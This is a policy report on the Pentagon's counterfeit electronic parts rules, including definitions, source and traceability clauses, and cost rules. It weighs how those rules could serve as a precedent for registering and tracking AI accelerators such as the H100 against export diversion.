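# Counterfeit Electronic Parts Rules as a Precedent for Authenticating and Tracing AI Chips

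## How chips reach their buyers, and where fakes get in

A counterfeit electronic part is a chip or other component that a seller knowingly passes off as authentic, new or of a higher grade than it is. Such parts have turned up in American military aircraft, helicopters and missile computers, and since about 2010 Congress, the Pentagon and the aerospace industry have developed purchasing rules, inspection standards and marking schemes to keep them out. Governments now want something similar for accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, but they worry mainly about genuine chips reaching people who shouldn't have them. How much the older measures can help depends first on how each kind of chip gets from factory to user, and on who has a reason to inspect it along the way.

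### From wafer to repair depot

A memory chip in a cockpit display starts as one of several hundred identical circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory builds up patterned layers of material. A saw cuts the wafer into separate circuits, called dies. Because a die is fragile, an assembly plant mounts it on a base, connects it with fine wires or beads of solder, and seals it in a plastic or ceramic enclosure called the package. The people who handle the chip after that normally never see the die, which is a large part of why fakes pass as genuine.

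Next, in final test, machines run the chip across its rated range of speed and temperature, and the manufacturer sorts the parts that pass into grades. The package carries the maker's name, a part number and a date code showing when the part was made. A military-grade part has to withstand a wider temperature range than a commercial one, but on the outside the two may differ only by a few printed characters.

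The original manufacturer (the company that designs the part or owns the design, and sells it under its own name) often does only some of this work itself. Pentagon officials say 88% of microelectronics production and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing happen overseas, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and China, according to Naval Technology's *Risky companies fall through the cracks as US speed up defence procurement*. Yet federal procurement records for 2020 to 2024 list the United States as the place of manufacture for nearly all of the $1.3 billion of microcircuits in them. The Pentagon can therefore learn very little from its purchase records about where its chips were made.

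After final testing, the memory chip goes to an authorised supplier, a distributor that has the original manufacturer's express permission to sell it. The distributor sells it to the company that makes the display, which sells the display to an aircraft builder, which sells the aircraft to the air force. Years later the display fails, and a repair depot needs another chip of the same kind.

The real chain has many more links. The F-35 fighter alone has more than 1,700 suppliers and roughly 300,000 parts, according to Defense News' *Fake parts* (2022), and the Air Force's roughly 12,000 direct suppliers depend on about a million companies further down. A Lockheed Martin director told the outlet that beyond the second or third layer, the system relies on trusting subcontractors to follow the rules, partly because suppliers treat their own sources as trade secrets. In August 2022 the Pentagon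 stopped accepting F-35s after Honeywell found that a magnet in an engine component had for years contained a Chinese alloy, in violation of procurement rules. The magnet worked and the Pentagon soon granted a waiver, but nobody at the top of the chain had known where the magnet came from.

Fakes can enter this route at nearly every stage. *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, lists the main ways, starting with used chips sold as new. These have made up most of the known counterfeit trade. A contracted factory can also overproduce, making more dies than the design owner ordered. Someone at the test stage can sell the rejects. A reseller can print a better grade or a later date on the package, or put the part in a different package. Another factory can copy the design and make clones.

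### Weapons outlive their chips

At some point in the display's life, the memory chip will no longer be on sale. This problem came up at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in November 2011, printed as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-340*. Ted Glum, who then ran the Pentagon's microelectronics unit, had told the committee that the armed forces depend on "a technology that obsoletes itself every 18 months". Senator Carl Levin, the chairman, added that systems using such a part may stay in service for 18 years or longer.

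The Pentagon can do little about this as a customer. It keeps aircraft such as the F-16 flying for decades, while chipmakers drop a product once demand falls. AcqNotes' *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages*, a guide to defence purchasing, describes the department as a minor consumer of electronic devices. As early as 1995, *Defense Inventory*, from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), relayed that manufacturers were paying more attention to commercial buyers and that the Pentagon expected its sources to shrink. The problem's official name, diminishing manufacturing sources and material shortages, is usually shortened to DMSMS. The Defense Standardization Program's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS)* defines it as the loss, or impending loss, of the maker or supplier of a needed item.

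An office that expects a part to go out of production can buy a last large stock, find an aftermarket maker with the original manufacturer's permission, or pay to redesign the circuit board. But GAO later found that individual weapons programmes varied in how they handled this, and that no department-wide policy clearly required them to act early.

A depot that has missed the last order can ground the aircraft, wait for a redesign, or go to an independent distributor, also called a broker, which resells parts without the original manufacturer's permission. Many brokers do useful and honest work by supplying old stock. Senator John McCain told the 2011 hearing that others are "simply conduits with a phone and a desk".

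Buyers also turn to them for other reasons. *Silicon Dating* (2020), a paper on estimating the age of chips, gives lower cost and shorter delivery as the usual ones. During the chip shortage of 2022, some components took as long as two years to arrive from approved sources. Such delays end when factories catch up, but the end of production is permanent, and the buyer still has an aircraft to repair. Horvath, in a study of the Air Force's supply chain, called the combination of ageing aircraft, manufacturers that have disappeared and frequent shortages a "target rich environment" for counterfeiting.

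### From scrapped board to new part

The raw material for the fakes is electronic waste. Discarded computers and circuit boards from the United States and elsewhere went to places such as Shantou in southern China, where workers took them apart by hand. Thomas Sharpe, who ran a distributor and a test laboratory for the defence industry, visited in July 2008. He told the U.S. Senate hearing that he had seen scrap piled outside buildings across whole districts, chips drying on a riverbank after being washed in the river, and women and children sorting parts on the pavement. Workers heated the boards to free the chips, sanded off the old markings, coated the surface to hide the scratches and printed new markings. The chips then went on sale in the electronics markets of nearby Shenzhen or online.

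Sharpe's interpreter told him that 30 to 40% of the parts in the Shenzhen market were counterfeit, but that figure is hearsay from one guide. Sharpe's account of the buyers is more useful. Local brokers and manufacturers shopped there openly, knew what they were buying, and accepted that up to 15% of the parts wouldn't work in exchange for saving about 70%. The deception began when brokers sold the same parts abroad as new and unused. Sharpe said people in Shantou regarded the trade as a sensible reuse of good products.

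*Silicon Dating* puts salvaged chips at 80 to 90% of all counterfeits, and *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) puts them at more than 80%. These figures can include only fakes that someone has detected. An overproduced chip comes off the same line as an authorised one and has no sanding marks, so overproduced chips may well make up a larger share of counterfeits than the figures suggest.

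A salvaged chip often contains a genuine die from the right maker and may pass an ordinary functional test, so some engineers thought it did little harm, but chipmakers disagreed. A Boeing engineer told the Senate investigators that many used parts are as reliable as new ones, and his counterpart at the contractor L-3 relied on system tests to show whether a part worked. Xilinx warned that the heat needed to remove a chip from its board can cause damage that stays hidden for an unpredictable time. L-3's records support that warning. In November 2010, one of its divisions noticed that the failure rate of a memory chip in its cockpit displays had risen from 8.5% to 27%, and a laboratory then found signs of resurfacing on the chips. By then, the division had installed parts from the suspect lot in more than 500 displays.

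The committee found about 1,800 cases of suspect parts, and its staff picked about 100 to trace back seller by seller. Levin described three of them at the hearing, including the memory chips.

| Aircraft | Part | Sellers, from the earliest known |
|---|---|---|
| SH-60B helicopter | Transistors in the night-vision and targeting unit | Huajie Electronics (Shenzhen), Pivotal Electronics (UK), E-Warehouse (California), Thomson Broadcast (Massachusetts), Technology Conservation Group, Texas Spectrum Electronics, Raytheon |
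| C-27J transport | Memory chips in the cockpit display | Hong Dark Electronic Trade (Shenzhen), Global IC Trading Group (California), L-3 Display Systems, Alenia, L-3 Integrated Systems |
| P-8A patrol aircraft | Chips in the ice detection module | Affiliate of A Access Electronics (Shenzhen), Abacus Technologies (Florida), Tandex Test Labs (California), BAE Systems, Boeing |

The helicopter transistors had earlier been scrapped in the United States. Thomson Broadcast sent them in a 72-pound lot to Technology Conservation Group, a recycler that also sold components. They seemed to be in their original packaging, so the recycler sold them as new. Fairchild, whose name was on them, later said it believed they weren't Fairchild devices. In the P-8A case, BAE had hired Tandex both to find the chips and to screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex screened the first 50 and passed on the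 other 250 or so without screening them.

Each resale put another American or British company between the aircraft and Shenzhen, and the final contractor knew only the company that had sold to it. Buying through better-known channels lowers the risk but does not remove it. *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain*, from the Pentagon information centre DSIAC, notes that fakes have also arrived through distributors that buyers trusted.

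### The accelerator's route

An accelerator begins in much the same way. Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the wafers. Packaging is more complex than for the memory chip. A specialised plant mounts one large processor die and several stacks of memory dies side by side on a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The finished module goes onto a board, often with seven others, and a server maker adds ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling.

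After that, Nvidia can't directly see where many of its chips go. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of a company filing, lists direct customers that include board makers, distributors, server manufacturers, cloud companies and system integrators, many of which sell on to others. For its 2026 financial year, Nvidia estimated that 76% of data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from users in the United States and Europe. It had to estimate this share because the company it bills is often not the one that will use the chips.

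A salvager would struggle to pass off old chips as AI accelerators, because data centres put accelerators to work within days and a relabelled chip from an old computer couldn't do the job. Governments care more about diversion, the movement of a genuine chip to a place or user that the rules forbid. Since August 2022 the United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China to keep its lead in AI, and a black market has grown in response. Smugglers usually import the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and ship them on, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. In 2025 vendors were openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen,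 the city that had supplied the helicopter transistors.

Buyers of smuggled AI chips turn to middlemen because the law keeps them from buying from the maker, whereas a depot does so because its part is obsolete. The depot wants an authentic chip and may receive a fake, but the buyer of a smuggled accelerator gets what it paid for, and any deception is aimed at the inspector. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* relays allegations that people connected with the server maker Super Micro arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Bangkok, and that the machines went straight to China. To satisfy compliance officers, the conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the stickers off genuine Nvidia products and put them on dummy servers, so an inspector who checked only the stickers would have found nothing wrong.

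The number of chips that have gone this way is uncertain. Engadget reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, US officials believe it exceeds 115,000. Nvidia says it has followed the rules and disputes that it missed warning signs.

Knowing a chip's model isn't enough to tell whether the chip is where it should be. American companies have won approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 less advanced accelerators, including Nvidia's H200, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). An official who finds an H200 in China therefore needs to know which H200 it is and whether a licence covers it. This need is the argument for a chip registry, a central record of each chip's identifier, owner, location and transfers.

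Knowing where a chip is isn't always enough, because Chinese companies can rent accelerators in other countries. They lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely points of diversion, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. It also requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s at Nvidia's published speed. A chip already installed abroad can fall under the rule later if its use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Authorities may therefore have to keep checking how an accelerator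 is used for as long as it runs, whereas a repair depot has mostly settled the question of a part's authenticity once the part is in the aircraft.

Nvidia said in late November 2026 that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such tracking a legal requirement.

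Defence buyers have had longer to develop their tools against counterfeits. Source rules require contractors to buy from original manufacturers and authorised suppliers where they can, and to keep records that trace each part's origin. Laboratories inspect and test parts bought from anyone else. The Pentagon has tried marking parts, including with the plant-DNA inks described in Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics*. DARPA has funded the dielet, a microscopic chip placed inside another chip's package to prove that chip's identity. The department also accredits the factories that make its most sensitive designs.

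## What counts as a counterfeit, and what a governed chip adds

At the end of 2011, weeks after the Senate hearing, Congress told the Pentagon to define "counterfeit electronic part" and to make its contractors responsible for keeping such parts out. The Pentagon published a draft definition in 2013 and a narrower final one in 2014. The final definition covers sellers who pass off one thing as another, so it fits a salvaged memory chip from Shantou well but a smuggled H100 poorly, because the H100's seller isn't deceiving the buyer. This difference matters for any governed accelerator, meaning one that a law or agreement requires someone to register, track or fit with a verification feature.

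### The defence definition, clause by clause

*Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), a standard clause for Pentagon contracts, contains the current definition of a counterfeit part. The part must be an "unlawful or unauthorized reproduction, substitution, or alteration", and someone must have knowingly misrepresented it as an authentic, unmodified part from the original manufacturer or from a source with written authority.

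Reproduction means copying, such as making chips from a design without permission. Substitution means supplying something other than what the label or the order describes. The clause's examples are a used part presented as new and a false grade, serial number, lot number, date code or performance figure. Most of the Shantou trade counts as substitution, even though the die inside is genuine. Alteration means changing the part itself, such as sanding off the markings and printing new ones.

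Honest businesses do some of the same things as counterfeiters, but the word "unauthorized" exempts them. A chipmaker may relabel its own products or license an aftermarket manufacturer to keep making a part the chipmaker has discontinued. The "current design activity", the organisation now responsible for the design, can also give permission.

The second condition, knowledge, is harder to apply. The clause doesn't specify who must have known, so a fake part that a contractor passes on in good faith is still counterfeit if an earlier seller lied about it. Whether the SH-60B helicopter's transistors, which a recycler had sold as new, met this condition depends on where they came from. If Fairchild was right that it hadn't made them, someone earlier in the supply chain had probably put Fairchild's name on another company's product, and they were counterfeit. But if they were real Fairchild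 transistors that somebody had used and thrown away, and the recycler honestly took them for new, it's difficult to identify anyone who knowingly misrepresented them. They might then not count as counterfeit, even though the navy would still have had used transistors in its helicopter.

The clause also defines "electronic part" as an integrated circuit, a single component such as a transistor, or a circuit assembly. In 2014 the Pentagon added a sentence to include embedded software and firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's hardware. People at a public meeting that June raised the question of removing the sentence, and the Pentagon proposed doing so in the Federal Register (2015). Taft's *DoD Proposes Changes to Counterfeit Electronic Parts Regulations* records that the Pentagon acknowledged that electronic parts may well contain software, but the current clause omits the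 sentence. The omission hardly matters for a memory chip, but it could matter for an accelerator, whose tracking feature may consist entirely of firmware.

### Why the Pentagon narrowed its draft

The draft definition in the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013) had three parts. The first covered unauthorised copies and substitutes, and the second covered anything misrepresented as an authorised item. The third was much broader, covering any "new, used, outdated, or expired item" from a legitimate source if someone misrepresented it to the end user as meeting the performance requirements for its intended use. A new chip straight from its maker could therefore have counted as counterfeit because of a fault nobody had noticed.

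Of the 50 respondents who commented on the draft, 23 addressed the definitions, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2014), which sets out and explains the final rule. Several complained that ordinary manufacturing defects would become counterfeits. Some feared liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that make false claims for government money. There was also a financial worry. The rule barred contractors, with some exceptions, from charging the Pentagon for counterfeits or for the work of replacing them, so a wider definition might leave contractors to pay for more themselves. Others asked who would decide a part's "intended use", since the Pentagon knows what a radar is for but probably doesn't know the function of each capacitor inside it.

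The Pentagon dropped the third part, limited the rule to electronic parts and added the element of intent. It said that outdated and recalled items could still count as counterfeit if they were unauthorised substitutions. One respondent had asked it to cover reckless and negligent misrepresentation as well, so that suppliers couldn't avoid the rule by failing to check their parts. The Pentagon refused because a supplier's negligence has no bearing on whether the part itself is counterfeit. That is reasonable, but the same is true of a supplier's dishonesty, which the Pentagon did put into the definition. A laboratory can show that someone has sanded a chip, but not what the seller knew about it.

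In practice, a second category solves much of this problem. A "suspect counterfeit" is a part for which credible evidence, such as an inspection or test, gives reasonable doubt that it is authentic. Nobody has to prove intent, and contractors must quarantine and report suspect parts just like confirmed ones. The 2013 draft required only information that gave "reason to believe" a part might be counterfeit. The Pentagon added "credible evidence" to tie the judgement more closely to facts. Foley's *DOD Final Rule on Counterfeit Electronic Parts* said this change might give contractors some reassurance. The Pentagon did not adopt a suggestion to treat every part from an unauthorised source as suspect unless that source followed industry standards for testing and verification.

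Many suspect parts may never be confirmed as counterfeit or genuine. One respondent told the Pentagon that only the original manufacturer can determine whether a part is counterfeit, that manufacturers mostly won't take part in investigations, and that it is often cheaper to scrap the parts and buy others.

### Seven kinds of counterfeit

Engineers who design tests need to know how a counterfeit originated, because used chips and copied chips differ from genuine ones in different ways. The research literature therefore sorts counterfeits by origin. The types below follow *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips*, except that reverse engineering, which the paper lists separately, comes under cloning here because a counterfeiter who recovers a design from a finished chip does so to copy it.

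| Type | Example | Place in the defence definition |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A broker sells a memory chip from a scrapped circuit board as new | Substitution: used part sold as new |
| Remarked | A reseller prints a military part number on a commercial chip | Substitution: false grade |
| Overproduced | A factory with an order for 1,000 dies makes 1,100 and sells the extra 100 | Reproduction, though the text doesn't mention overproduction |
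| Out of specification | Someone at a test plant sells chips that failed, under a better part number | Substitution: false performance |
| Cloned | A factory copies a customer's design files and makes the chip for itself | Reproduction |
| Forged documents | A seller supplies a fake safety certificate with a batch of chips | Usually substitution, if the certificate gives false details of the part |
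| Tampered | An outside design house adds a hidden circuit that opens a back door | Alteration |

A single chip can be several types of counterfeit at once. The Shantou workshops produced chips that were both recycled and remarked, and a seller could easily add a forged certificate.

Overproduction is the hardest case to fit within the definition. During the 2013 consultation, a respondent asked the Pentagon to add the words "reproduction" and "overrun". The final text includes "reproduction" but not "overrun". It also counts a contract manufacturer as an "original manufacturer", so a factory might argue that its extra dies came from the source their markings suggest. That argument is probably wrong, because the clause describes a contract manufacturer as one that produces goods under contract, and no contract covers the extra dies. Still, a rule for accelerators would do better to mention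 overproduction by name.

In the SRAM paper's example of tampering, a supplier changes the design before the buyer sees the chip, and an honest buyer would want to find out. With a governed accelerator, the threat may instead come from the holder, who could tamper with a chip that left the factory in perfect order.

### Four questions about one chip

For the memory chip in a cockpit display, "is it counterfeit?" is usually all that the depot needs to ask. For a governed accelerator, it helps to separate four questions:

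- Is it authentic? The company named on the chip must have made it or authorised it.
- Is it unaltered? The hardware and firmware must be as the manufacturer released or approved them.
- Is it on the books? An official record, such as a chip registry, must contain an entry for this particular chip.
- Is it with a permitted holder? Whoever has it must be allowed to have it, and in that place.

The defence definition covers the first two questions, and only where someone has knowingly misrepresented the answer. It partly covers the third by listing false serial numbers, but an authentic chip doesn't become counterfeit because someone lost its paperwork. Contractors have a separate duty to keep records. The definition doesn't cover the fourth question, because who owns a chip doesn't affect whether it is genuine.

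The Chip Security Act addresses that fourth question. The bill would require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect their chips have reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June 2026, would add a version of it to the House's annual defence bill. The amendment would apply to advanced chips and computers for data centres. Each one sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. Those destinations are countries under an American arms embargo and any others that the Commerce Department names. The mechanism could be a location check that exchanges signals with a trusted server, a periodic on-site audit, or a statement from a reliable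 company that all its chips are accounted for.

The right to hold a chip can also change overnight. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. A distributor holding H100s had the same chips the next day but could freely send them to fewer companies.

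Answering the third question depends on someone keeping records. The amendment would allow Commerce to maintain a record of each covered chip's location and current user, but would not require it to. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised the same gap in an earlier committee version, arguing that the records would help enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but is right that the record is optional, because the text uses the word "may". Without a registry, an official could use location checks to find the chips that respond, but not to learn how many others should be responding.

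Even a full record would be limited in scope. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, or to apply the mechanism requirements to companies that fabricate chips without designing them. The second limit would leave out TSMC, which is in the best position to count H100 dies. However, Commerce could still require manufacturers to supply information for the record.

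Congress had not passed any of this by early December 2026, though the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) reported on 3 December that lawmakers were still considering location trackers. It quoted the head of an advocacy group who put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%.

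### Four hard cases

The Pentagon's clause binds its contractors and does not apply to a data centre in Malaysia. But it is an obvious text for lawmakers to borrow from, and a few awkward cases show how its wording would apply to AI chips.

| Case | Authentic? | Unaltered? | On the books? | Permitted holder? | Counterfeit under the defence definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accelerator smuggled abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with the wrong location | No | No |
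| Genuine accelerator with its verification feature disabled | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown | Only if someone passes it off as unmodified, and doubtful if the change is in firmware |
| Factory's unrecorded extra die | No, though physically identical | Yes | No | Unknown | Probably, once someone sells it as authorised |
| Empty server shell with a real serial number | No | Nothing inside to examine | The number is | Appears so | Doubtful, as it may contain no electronic part |

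The smuggled accelerator is genuine, so it would pass every test that a counterfeit-detection laboratory could run. Someone has probably lied about its destination on the export papers, and better chip inspection alone would not catch that.

Disabling a verification feature alters the chip, but a holder who does so for private use isn't selling it. The holder might still tell an inspector that the chip is unmodified. That could make the chip a counterfeit, because the current clause doesn't specify who has to be deceived, whereas the third part of the 2013 draft referred to the end user. Firmware is a bigger obstacle, because Huizenga's amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require location features that need hardware changes. The holder may therefore only need to alter software, which the defence definition no longer mentions.

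The amendment handles this case more directly. It would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence that someone has tried to disable or fool the mechanism. A defence contractor has to act when credible evidence casts doubt on a part, but under the amendment a chip that stopped responding could be enough to require a report, once there had been reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

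The extra die creates the opposite problem. It isn't in the registry, so no alarm goes off when it fails to report its location. An inspector who examined it would find a sound chip, and could discover the problem only by comparing it with the factory's production records or looking for an identifier that the factory should have registered.

The server shell carries a serial number that belongs to a real machine and turns up where it should. An official who checked only the registry would approve it, which is what the alleged conspirators in the Super Micro case were counting on. The Pentagon lists a false serial number as an example of substitution, but a metal box with no circuits is hardly an electronic part. To catch the shell, the inspector has to return to the first question and confirm that there is a real accelerator behind the label.

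## Approved sources and the paper trail

Section 818 of the 2012 defence authorisation act required a definition of counterfeit parts, made contractors responsible for keeping them out, and specified which suppliers contractors should use. The Pentagon implements the law through two standard contract clauses. The detection clause, *252.246-7007 Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System*, requires a contractor to run a system for keeping counterfeits out. The sources clause, *252.246-7008 Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), sets the order in which contractors must try suppliers and the records they must keep. Both clauses treat a part as safer if the buyer can trace it to its maker.

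### The detection system

The detection clause applies to a prime contractor (a company that contracts directly with the Pentagon) only if it is subject to the Cost Accounting Standards, federal bookkeeping rules that apply mainly to larger contractors. Subcontractors don't get this exemption because it is in the clause's opening sentence, which the prime contractor must leave out when it copies the clause into its subcontracts. A small distributor therefore needs a detection system to sell chips to a large contractor, but not to win a Pentagon contract reserved for small businesses. The Department of Defense considered exempting small subcontractors in 2016, but its policy experts rejected the idea.

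The system has to cover twelve areas:

| Area | What the contractor needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Training | Trained staff |
| 2. Inspection and testing | Tests that suit the risk, with criteria for accepting and rejecting parts |
| 3. Proliferation | Processes to stop counterfeits from spreading |
| 4. Traceability | A way to track parts from the original manufacturer until the government accepts the finished product |
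| 5. Suppliers | Purchases that follow the sources clause |
| 6. Reporting and quarantine | A procedure for reporting counterfeit and suspect parts and keeping them off the market |
| 7. Confirmation | Methods for identifying suspect parts and quickly settling whether they are counterfeit |
| 8. Design and upkeep | A working detection system, which may follow a government or industry standard |
| 9. Subcontracts | The same requirements for subcontractors at every level that trade in parts or test them |
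| 10. Current knowledge | A way to follow counterfeiting trends and update its own methods |
| 11. Warnings | A check of published counterfeit reports, to avoid buying the parts they describe |
| 12. Obsolete parts | Controls that keep authentic parts available for as long as the product is in use |

The clause leaves some of these areas largely to the contractor, such as how to stop counterfeits from spreading and how much training is enough. It is more precise about choosing tests. The contractor has to consider how likely it is to receive a counterfeit, how likely the test is to catch it, and how much harm the part could do once installed. The clause gives no formula, but the first two can be combined. If 5% of a broker's chips were fake and a test caught 80% of the fakes, about one in every hundred chips bought would be an undetected fake. That might be tolerable in an office printer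 but not in a missile. However, the contractor only has to consider consequences it has been told about, and a distributor three levels down may not know where its chips are going.

The Pentagon checks the detection system as part of a wider review of the contractor's purchasing. The current procedure is in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44*, issued by the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name). Once a contractor expects more than $50 million in government sales over the next 12 months, an official decides whether it needs a review. If the review finds a "material weakness", the contractor has 30 days to respond. If the weakness remains, the official disapproves the purchasing system, and the contractor has 45 days to fix the weakness or submit a plan to fix it. Under a clause in many contracts, the Pentagon also withholds payments in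 the meantime.

A material weakness is a fault that creates more than a remote chance that significant errors in the contractor's business information will go uncorrected. This is an accounting test of the contractor's records, so a contractor could fail it without ever having bought a counterfeit part, or pass it with orderly files that include certificates forged by a supplier.

### Where a contractor may buy

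The sources clause covers many more companies, because this part of section 818 applies to every Department of Defense contractor and subcontractor that supplies electronic parts. The department refused to exempt small businesses, cheap purchases or ordinary commercial products. It argued that even an inexpensive part can cause a critical aircraft failure, and that a large share of proven counterfeits had been bought as commercial goods. It estimated that the rule would affect about 52,000 small companies.

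The clause divides purchases into three categories:

- **The part is in production, or an approved source has it in stock.** The contractor must buy from the original manufacturer, an authorised supplier, or a reseller that gets such parts only from those two.
- **The part is out of production and none of those sources has it.** The contractor may use a supplier that it has vetted and approved itself, such as an independent distributor. It must follow established industry standards when doing so and take responsibility for the parts' authenticity.
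- **No source in the first two categories can supply it.** The contractor may buy elsewhere, but must promptly notify the Pentagon's contracting officer in writing. It is also responsible for inspecting, testing and authenticating the parts, and must show the Pentagon the results on request.

The duties in the third category also apply in two other situations. In the first, a subcontractor other than the original manufacturer refuses to accept the clause. Several respondents to the Pentagon's 2015 draft said that companies making ordinary commercial circuit boards often refuse. In the second, the contractor can't confirm that a part is new and that the supplier hasn't mixed it with used, refurbished or returned parts. The duties then apply even if the supplier is authorised.

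Some respondents wanted contractors to try the maker and its authorised suppliers before any reseller, however carefully the reseller chose its stock. The Department of Defense replied that section 818 gives all three equal priority. But a reseller's description of itself is weak evidence of where it gets its parts. When the department proposed the rule, it warned that an "authorized reseller" is free to buy from independent distributors.

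A contractor also can't go to a broker just because the maker has a long waiting list. The 2015 draft would have allowed the second category for parts that were out of production *or* out of stock. The Pentagon changed "or" to "and", and explained that even an immediate need doesn't let a contractor look elsewhere for a part still in production. This applied even during the 2022 chip shortage, when a contractor could face a two-year wait for such a part.

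In the second category, the contractor doesn't need permission in advance. The Department of Defense amended the clause in 2018, after Congress had called for officials to approve these suppliers as well as review them. Even so, the contractor may still buy from them unless the Pentagon objects. In 2015, one respondent had warned of a loophole that would let a contractor that found an obsolete part at a dubious broker quickly approve the broker and avoid notifying anyone. The Pentagon pointed out that the contractor would have to follow industry standards, take responsibility for the parts and face a possible audit. These requirements may deter a careful company, but the contractor's own judgement of the broker still determines whether it has to notify the Pentagon.

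The third category doesn't require approval either, only a notice explaining what the contractor is buying, from whom and why. A subcontractor sends its notice up through each company above it. The Pentagon expected about 2,550 such notices a year. The National Law Review's *Cross Your Heart and Hope to Die* (2016) presumed that the contracting officer could still refuse to accept the parts.

### When the trail breaks

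Any contractor that isn't the part's original manufacturer or authorised supplier must have a way of tracking the part from its maker to the government's acceptance of the finished product. The clause lets the contractor match its tracking effort to how serious the part's failure would be. If the contractor can't trace a part, it must inspect, test and authenticate that part, even if it had approved the supplier. The 2015 draft would also have let contractors respond to an untraceable part by considering a different one, but the Pentagon removed this option because it thought the government should make that decision.

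Respondents warned that many parts already in the supply chain had no complete history. Several said that the industry doesn't normally track individual parts by serial number through the whole supply chain, and one called the cost of doing so prohibitive. The clause doesn't require serial-number tracking and lets contractors choose their own method of tracing parts. Contractors keep the records themselves and show them to the Pentagon on request, and there is no central record of who has owned each chip.

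Even so, before the rule took effect, the Department of Defense estimated that keeping these records would cost about $76 million a year, or 30 hours for each of nearly 79,000 companies. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of a chip registry, which would need a record for every accelerator but would cover far fewer products and companies.

### Who pays for a fake

On some contracts, the Pentagon reimburses a company's "allowable" costs. For contractors under the Cost Accounting Standards, section 818 generally disallowed the cost of counterfeit or suspect parts and of the rework needed to remove them. Replacing a cheap chip could be expensive for these contractors, because someone has to open up every display that contains one.

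Congress softened this in the defence authorisation act for 2016 by widening an exception known as the safe harbour. As the Department of Defense summarised it, a contractor can charge these costs if it:

- bought the parts in accordance with the source rules;
- discovered the counterfeits; and
- gave the government timely notice.

A respondent who had read the same amendment added a fourth condition, that the contractor have a detection and avoidance system. The conditions give contractors a reason to look for fakes. A contractor that finds and reports counterfeit chips in its own displays may recover the cost of replacing them, but one that leaves the Pentagon to find them probably can't.

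The safe harbour covers only those costs. It wouldn't protect a contractor from liability if a counterfeit chip caused a helicopter to crash. One respondent asked for wider protection for contractors that had assessed the risk in good faith but couldn't trace an old part to its maker. The Pentagon replied that the law dealt only with costs.

The National Law Review described the clauses as close to "strict liability", meaning liability regardless of fault. That is a fair description of the second category, where the contractor is responsible for parts made and sold by others. It fits less well where the safe harbour applies or where the parts came from the Pentagon's own stock. The government is responsible for the authenticity of parts from its stock. It must replace any counterfeits promptly and free of charge, and consider giving the contractor more time to deliver.

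Contractors can treat the record-keeping and testing needed to comply with the sources clause like other contract costs, so the Pentagon ends up paying for much of it. Small companies still worried about the expense. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy suggested that the Pentagon support an insurance pool or use its own laboratories to help small companies test parts. The Pentagon said that insurance was outside the rule's scope, that it lacked the resources for the testing, and that such help would shift responsibility away from its prime contractors.

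### Reporting to the shared database

A contractor subject to the detection clause must report a counterfeit part as soon as it learns of one or has reason to suspect one, though the clause doesn't set a number of days. It reports to its contracting officer and to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a database that government agencies and companies share. The duty covers parts the contractor has bought for the Pentagon and finished equipment that contains them.

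The contractor must also keep the suspect parts and can't return them to the seller, even for a refund, until someone has established that they are authentic. Otherwise the seller could offer them to another customer. Because contractors must also check GIDEP before buying, one contractor's discovery can protect others. If the clause had applied to L-3 in November 2010, when a laboratory found that memory chips from its cockpit displays had been resurfaced, L-3 would have had to post a warning, and other buyers would have had to check for it.

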